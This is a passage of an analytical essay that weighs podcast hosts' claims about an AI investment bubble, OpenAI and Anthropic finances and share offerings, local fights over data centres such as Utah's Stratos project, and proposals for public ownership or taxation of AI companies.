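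Baker also compares AI to the internet, but he expects less from AI. He said the internet boom raised annual productivity growth by about 1.5 percentage points. The highest credible estimate he had seen for AI was 0.5 points, and the economist Daron Acemoglu had put it at 0.07. Acemoglu made that estimate in 2024, when the models could do far less than they can now, so it's a poor guide to how AI will affect the economy. Baker's warning about crashes doesn't depend on Acemoglu's estimate. The Nasdaq fell by about 80 per cent after the dot-com boom, and American employment took years to recover, even though the internet later changed the world much as its promoters had said.

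Since June, investors have become more selective. OpenAI's annualised revenue, which projects recent sales over a full year, was $25 billion at the end of February, according to Engadget's *OpenAI files SEC paperwork to go public*. Landymore's *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (2026) puts it at $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier and a fifth below what the company had hoped for. OpenAI's operating loss last quarter was $13.5 billion. Its third-quarter revenue was only about $10 billion, according to remarks by its president, Greg Brockman, reported in Blake's *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reports that investors showed less interest than OpenAI expected. The company cut the valuation it sought from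 at least $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion, still well above March's $852 billion.

Anthropic has done better. In May it had annualised revenue of $47 billion and a valuation of $965 billion, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic vaults to a $965 billion valuation with new funding* (2026). Fortune reported in November, citing a securities filing, that the company took in $17 billion in the third quarter and had an operating loss that was small by the industry's standards. It went public on 19 November at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Its shares rose 17 per cent that day while American indexes fell to seven-month lows, according to Stan's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026).

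Investors' hesitation over OpenAI suggests this is not a pure mania, but the prices still assume years of rapid growth. Anthropic's shares went on sale at about 22 times its annualised third-quarter revenue, and OpenAI is asking for 25 times, even though its sales have stopped growing.

The news since June partly supports Ball's point about cheap Chinese models. The House chairs' November report found that American start-ups and large companies, including Airbnb and DoorDash, were adopting them because they were cheap, easy to customise and good. Yet Anthropic's customers were paying it far more than in the spring, as one would expect if Enjeti is right about a real technological edge. Many companies probably use a cheap model for routine work and pay for the best one for hard tasks.

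If Ball is right that AI will become a cheap utility, her fear that a few owners will hold lasting power over it needs more support, because a company cannot charge monopoly prices for long when its customers can easily switch to something nearly as good. Her two concerns are more consistent if the owners' wealth comes from the bubble itself. Baker makes this point about Elon Musk, who he says became a trillionaire through SpaceX's share price while the company was losing money. Musk can borrow against such wealth or spend it on elections while it lasts, but a crash would take much of it away. The owners' power would last only if something kept competitors out, as a government ban on Chinese models would. Enjeti's guess about the stake therefore supports Ball's argument about oligarchs better than her own guess about a bailout does.

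### SpaceX and small savers

On 8 June the hosts also worried that ordinary people would end up owning overpriced shares. SpaceX, which also owns Musk's AI company xAI, was about to sell shares to the public, and the research firm Morningstar thought it was worth less than half of the $1.75 trillion it was aiming for. One host, apparently Enjeti, called it a "huge red flag" that the broker Fidelity had opened the sale to customers with as little as $2,000 in their accounts. Fidelity would also penalise customers who sold within 15 days, with a lifetime ban from its share offerings after a third early sale. The other host, apparently Ball, was more concerned about people who would end up with the shares without choosing them. The S&P 500's managers had refused to admit SpaceX early, but the Nasdaq had agreed, so funds that track the Nasdaq's index would have to buy the shares for their savers.

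The sale went ahead that week. Space Daily's *SpaceX is being fast-tracked into major stock indexes* (2026) reports that the company raised roughly $75 billion at a valuation near $1.77 trillion and began trading on 12 June. Investors had ignored Morningstar's estimate, and index funds were about to buy the stock, much as Ball had said.

SpaceX alone poses a modest risk to a typical saver. If it made up 2 per cent of a retirement fund and lost half its value, the fund would lose 1 per cent. A fall across all the AI companies would hurt far more, because they make up so much of the market. There is also a case for letting small investors into new share offerings. Brokers used to keep most of these for rich clients, who gained when a price jumped on the first day. According to *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026), Anthropic set aside up to 20 per cent of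 its offering for small investors. Those who got shares at the offering price were 17 per cent ahead by the evening.

### Anthropic and its founders

Ball was probably also the host who called Anthropic "the most responsible on the safety front", though the evidence is weaker than for the bailout remark. The speaker was following up on Stein's answer to the bailout question, which Ball apparently asked. The speaker qualified the praise by calling the company "not perfect" in the same sentence. Stein agreed that Anthropic's lack of enthusiasm for the stake was interesting. He wondered whether OpenAI was keener because it was less popular, or because Altman was closer to the administration.

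Anthropic's filing to go public, in October 2026, complicates its image as a more responsible company. Fortune reported in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...* (2026) that the seven co-founders control a single special share that carries 50.1 per cent of the vote on most matters. The main exception is the board, where the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly hold company stock, elects a majority of the directors. The founders' control ends if fewer than three of them remain in their holding company for 90 days.

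The founders have also promised to give away 80 per cent of their shares, a pledge that Inquisitr's *Anthropic IPO raises record $81 billion at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026) values at $112 billion. At that valuation, their total holding would be worth about $140 billion, or roughly 9 per cent of the company. Anthropic is putting another 5 per cent of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund for philanthropy. Altman offered the government the same proportion of OpenAI.

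Few of the people Ball calls oligarchs have promised to give away so much money, but the founders can do so without losing their majority of votes. They can argue that the arrangement protects the company's safety work, because ordinary shareholders might push for faster releases and higher profits. The public still has to trust seven people it did not choose, as it does with Musk at SpaceX and Mark Zuckerberg at Meta, who also hold shares with extra votes.

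Such shares would also limit what public ownership could achieve. If the government held 5 per cent of Anthropic's ordinary shares, it would have about 2.5 per cent of the votes on most matters. If it held half of the ordinary shares, it would have about a quarter of the votes, and the founders could still outvote it. To give the government the control that Sanders wants, Congress would have to change the voting rules as well as take the shares.

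## Data centres, public ownership and control of AI

Ball thinks people have more power over the data centres where AI runs than over the voting rules of a company like Anthropic, which few can change. In *JD Gaslights On Trump Not Caring About US Finances* (2026), the 14 May episode of her show Breaking Points, she said people had drawn a line at data centres "because it is the pressure point they have". A company can write AI software without permission, but running it takes land, water and a great deal of electricity, and local officials often have some say over these.

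Ball cited a poll in which seven in ten Americans said they would oppose a data centre near them. Democracy Now! identifies it as a Gallup poll and reports that the opposition spans the political spectrum. The result suggests that local campaigns could attract many supporters. It is weaker evidence of attitudes to oligarchs, since people can object to noise, water use or higher bills without caring who owns the company.

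### The Utah case

The show's main example was the Stratos Project, a complex that the investor and television personality Kevin O'Leary wants to build in Box Elder County, Utah. According to Deseret News (2026), the plan covered 40,000 acres and would eventually consume 9 gigawatts, far more than the whole state uses at its peak. O'Leary spoke of $15 billion in the clip that Ball and Enjeti played, while *Shark Tank’s Kevin O’Leary wants to build a massive $100 billion data* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) gave a figure of $100 billion.

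The clip came from a debate with the conservative host Tucker Carlson, who asked how O'Leary knew that most residents wanted the project. O'Leary replied that the county's three commissioners had all voted for it. "They're elected officials," he said. "That's how you do it." Carlson asked how hard it would be for O'Leary, Amazon, Microsoft and Google to "subvert three county commissioners in rural Utah".

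Nobody has shown that anyone subverted them, and the big technology companies were only potential tenants. But O'Leary also said the county had asked him to come, which Commissioner Lee Perry's account contradicts. In KUER's *Box Elder's commissioners felt their hands were tied* (2026), Perry said he and his colleagues had heard only rumours until a landowner called around the end of March. O'Leary had been talking to state officials, including the governor, since early January. The Military Installation Development Authority (MIDA), a state agency that promotes development, approved the project on 24 April, and the county voted on 4 May. The Salt Lake Tribune (2026) reported that, after interruptions from the crowd, the commissioners moved to a back room and streamed the rest of the meeting.

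This supports Ball's view that wealth buys access, since a rich investor reached the governor almost three months before the county's commissioners knew much about the plan. It doesn't prove that access changed the decision, because the governor already wanted more building in Utah and saw AI data centres as a matter of national security.

Perry argued that his vote had made no difference. The land was private, came with water rights and had no zoning, so a developer could have taken plans directly to the county's building official, who could have rejected them only on safety grounds. Perry said that by voting yes he had at least won fire trucks, ambulances and more tax revenue for the county. But state law required the county's consent for a MIDA project, and the tax breaks came through MIDA. O'Leary told Carlson that without incentives he could build in Texas or Mississippi instead. If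 he meant it, a no vote might have sent him away.

O'Leary's company would receive generous tax breaks. It would get back its personal property tax on the data centre and 80 per cent of its real property tax, and would pay an energy tax of 0.5 per cent instead of 6 per cent. MIDA expected even the lower energy tax to bring the county about $30 million a year in the first phase, or roughly $500 per resident. O'Leary also promised 10,000 construction jobs and 2,000 permanent ones. These would be large gains for a rural county of just under 60,000 people. The full energy tax would raise twelve times as much, but only if O'Leary still built there. Carlson's best point was about accountability: "If you take money from taxpayers you should expect them to weigh in."

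In June, Perry, his fellow commissioner Boyd Bingham and the state Senate president, Stuart Adams, who led MIDA's board, all lost Republican primaries, at least partly because of the project, according to KSL's *Data center developers move forward despite voter backlash*. "Elections change personnel," the chief executive of O'Leary's company said, "they don't change the work in front of us."

Opponents also tried to force a referendum, but the county rejected their petition and they appealed. Banta's *A fight over one word could help decide whether Box Elder voters* (2026) explains that the case depends on whether the county's approval is "irrevocable" under state law and whether the commissioners' decisions were "administrative". The question did not reach the November ballot. On 2 December the commissioners banned data centres that need 10 megawatts or more from the county's unincorporated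 areas and zoned the land that had no zoning. KSL's *After Stratos controversy, Box Elder County leaders ban big data centers* reports that Stratos is exempt.

The campaign won concessions. O'Leary agreed to halve the site after what Cabrera (2026) called a "stunning public outcry" in *O’Leary agrees to cut Stratos data center area in half*. By October his company had limited the first phase to 1.5 gigawatts and promised to publish its water use every year, according to KSL's *Box Elder County data center plans quietly edging ahead*. So Ball is right that local people have some power. But O'Leary's appeal to elected officials is weaker than it sounds, because voters could remove those officials but have not been able to undo what they approved.

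### The Lake Tahoe claim

One of the hosts, apparently Enjeti, also said that nearly 50,000 people around Lake Tahoe had learned that NV Energy would stop serving their homes the following year and send the electricity to data centres in Nevada. He asked how citizens could have no say in this.

The claim is misleading. Households on the California side of the lake buy their electricity from Liberty Utilities, which took over that part of the network in 2011 and has bought most of its power wholesale from NV Energy. Liberty now has to replace that supplier, so its customers face uncertain prices, not a blackout. Demand from data centres makes replacement power harder to find, but the supply contract was left over from the 2011 sale and might have ended anyway.

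Enjeti's question about consent is still a good one, because Californians cannot vote in Nevada, which has both the data centres and the regulators who oversee NV Energy. A local campaign at Lake Tahoe would also have no building site to block.

### Does blocking a data centre change who owns AI?

A county that rejects a data centre does not change who owns the AI companies. O'Leary would be the landlord of the Utah data centre, and if the state stopped him, Microsoft or Google could rent space elsewhere. AI Now Institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* describes a project that moved across the state line after meeting resistance in Memphis.

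The Washington Examiner's *We’ve seen the data center hysterics before* reports that more than a hundred communities have passed moratoriums and that legislators in at least 14 states have introduced bills to freeze construction. In June, Seattle paused applications for large data centres for a year. *Seattle's data center moratorium* (2026), an opinion article in The Seattle Times, calls the pause symbolic and costly. Maine's legislature passed the first statewide moratorium, but the governor vetoed it. New York imposed one by executive order for up to a year. Brookings concludes that such measures will not slow the national build-out, while Tech Policy Press values them mainly because they give communities time to work out lasting rules.

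The *Washington Examiner* article compares the campaigns to the "moral panic" over nuclear power in the 1970s, especially the fight over the Seabrook plant in New Hampshire. The comparison should worry the industry, because Seabrook opened years late and with one reactor instead of two. Local opposition can make building slower and more expensive even when it fails to stop a project.

A national halt could do more. Senator Bernie Sanders and Congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed stopping new data centres above 20 megawatts until Congress passes a comprehensive AI law. Jacobin's *Stop the AI Build-Out, Start the Fight* (2026) explicitly treats a moratorium as leverage to win democratic control of AI. This is the most plausible way for opposition to data centres to affect ownership, but it needs Congress, so it lacks the local character that appealed to Ball. It could also backfire,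 because the largest companies already have huge data centres and a ban on new ones would protect them from newcomers.

David Sacks makes a related case against regulation in general. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of spreading fear to capture regulators and said the resulting state laws were hurting start-ups. This is a fair warning about rules that every company must pay to follow, but it is weaker against a law such as New York's RAISE Act, which applies only to the largest developers.

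Sacks also argues that heavy regulation would help China, and O'Leary told Carlson that Americans should want him "to beat the Chinese". The journalist Derek Thompson raised a similar concern as a guest on Breaking Points' *Bibi Blames Social Media For Anti-Israel Criticism* (2026), an episode that Ball did not host. According to its automatic summary, he warned that a populist backlash could push data centres overseas and create security risks. This concern is serious if computing power matters in a contest with China, but it doesn't settle who should own the data centres or whether Utah should hand back 80 per cent of a property tax.

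Thompson also qualifies Ball's complaint about electricity prices. According to the same summary, transformers, copper and transmission lines are raising prices more than data centres are. Still, electricity bills are one of the few issues on which voters may have direct power over the industry. Fortune's *Data centers* coverage reported that Democrats won control of Georgia Power's regulator in November for the first time in 30 years. It described the midterms as having "repriced" the AI build-out without stopping it.

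By then many people inside the AI companies also wanted outside restraint. In July employees of several leading labs signed a letter on slowing down. Fortune (2026) reported that the labs wanted neutral, government-backed rules that bound every company at once, because a company that slowed down alone would fall behind its rivals. In September OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" once one grasps the stakes, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Slower development would give the public more time to decide what it wants, but the same people would still own the companies. Ball's views on these proposals, a national moratorium and special taxes for AI companies are hard to document.

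### Exley's plan for a crash

The guest on 14 May, Zach Exley, is a former adviser to Sanders who runs the think tank New Consensus. He told Ball that people should fight data centres as hard as they could, but that the fight would be a distraction if they lost sight of what AI will do to work.

Exley expects AI to do any job that a person can do on a computer within a few years. Companies will lay off staff, who will then spend less, so other companies will lose sales and lay off more people. In past slumps, governments broke this cycle by giving people money, and new industries eventually hired them. This time, Exley said, AI will do the new jobs too, and people will be like horses after engines replaced them. AI companies will fail along with everyone else because capitalism "needs customers", and because their products are too similar to sell at monopoly prices. Exley argued that the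 public should then buy their assets cheaply rather than bail them out.

The weak step in Exley's argument is the one from unemployment to collapse. If machines produce as much as people did, the goods will still exist, and a government could keep people buying by taxing the owners and paying everyone else. Exley concedes that such payments have worked since the Second World War. A collapse would therefore require governments to fail to respond, even if the technology succeeds. The assets are also not cheap yet, since half of Anthropic would cost $750 billion at its November valuation. Exley expected the crisis to become obvious within a year or two, and that period has not ended.

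Schneier and Sanders (Nathan Sanders, not the senator) make a proposal similar to his in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026). They argue that people who distrusted corporate AI founded both labs and then gave in to the same market pressures. Their condition, rejection by the markets, has not been met at Anthropic, whose shares rose on the first day of trading.

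Ball called Exley's work "extremely important" and urged viewers to read his report. She did not say that she expected capitalism to collapse or that she supported his plan to buy the companies.

### Ball and the sceptics on the left

Ball is closer to Exley on whether the technology is real. One host, apparently Ball, told him that many progressives dismissed AI as "marketing gimmicks". They think companies promise to replace workers because only that promise can justify their share prices. The host was playing devil's advocate, and Ball's remarks in June show that she doesn't share this view.

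The technology writer Brian Merchant takes a more careful sceptical view. In a Carnegie Endowment interview, he accepted that AI can write code but said people still have to check the results and companies still have to show a return on their investment. He is right that a useful tool can be a bad investment. The cruder view, that AI is little more than a better search engine, is no longer credible given what current models do in software and mathematics. Executives profit from exaggerating, but that doesn't make their predictions false.

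The disagreement affects what the left should prepare for. If AI is mostly hype, the main task is to keep public money out of it until the bubble bursts. If Ball is right that AI is both a bubble and a lasting change, the technology will still be valuable after the crash, and the public also needs a plan for who will own it.

Other socialists accept that AI is powerful and still reject public ownership. Jacobin's *The Socialist Case Against Nationalizing AI* (2026) calls AI a weapon "designed to cheapen labor and concentrate power", whoever owns it. That goes too far, because an owner can choose which tasks to automate and how to divide the savings. Jacobin's *Don’t Just Nationalize AI. Democratize It* (2026) objects more convincingly that elites could keep control of a publicly owned AI company unless workers and citizens had real power over it. Box Elder County illustrates this danger,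 since MIDA, a public body, approved Stratos before most residents had heard of the project.

### "Do they actually need us all?"

Late in the interview, one of the hosts, probably Ball, pointed out that the wealthy already account for much of consumer spending and asked, "Do they actually need us all?" The speaker can't be identified with certainty from the recording, but Enjeti said at the end that he was "just sitting here" because he had to think about the argument more, which suggests it was Ball.

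Exley answered that the richest fifth of Americans do more than half the spending, and that many of them would be among the first to lose their jobs. He imagined the owners of the economy moving to New Zealand with their own factories and data centres. He said the public should let them go but keep the means of production that everyone had built together.

The host's question is more troubling than Exley's forecast, which assumes that the rich depend on everyone else as customers and will suffer if everyone else is poor. If the rich don't need those customers, ordinary people lose much of their bargaining power. Workers have won higher pay and shorter hours largely because they could refuse to work. People whose labour and spending nobody needs can still vote and refuse to have a data centre built next door, so the local campaigns matter for more than electricity bills. However, Exley expects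 very capable AI to run on a phone within a few years. If he is right, the data centres will matter less, but their owners will also find it harder to control who uses AI.

In May, Axios collected billionaires' own plans for sharing the wealth. Jeff Bezos wants the lower-earning half of Americans to pay no federal income tax. They already pay only about 3 per cent of the total, and an income tax cut does nothing for someone who has lost a job and has no income. Elon Musk wants the federal government to send out cheques large enough to provide a "universal HIGH INCOME". That would help far more, but people would depend on a government over which Musk has much more influence than they do.

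Sam Altman now favours giving everyone a share of computing power instead of cash. That share could be valuable to people who can use it, though less so if Exley is right that very capable AI will soon run on a phone. OpenAI has also proposed taxes on automated labour and a four-day week, and its foundation has committed $250 million to helping workers and communities cope.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has urged billionaires to support higher taxes on AI wealth, warning that otherwise they will get "a bad version designed by a mob". His argument appeals to billionaires' fear of the public, so it works only while the public can still threaten them. Senator Elizabeth Warren wants new taxes on wealth and on data centres. Unlike a county moratorium, a federal tax on data centres would still apply if a developer moved to another state. It would raise public money without giving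 the public a say over what the companies build.
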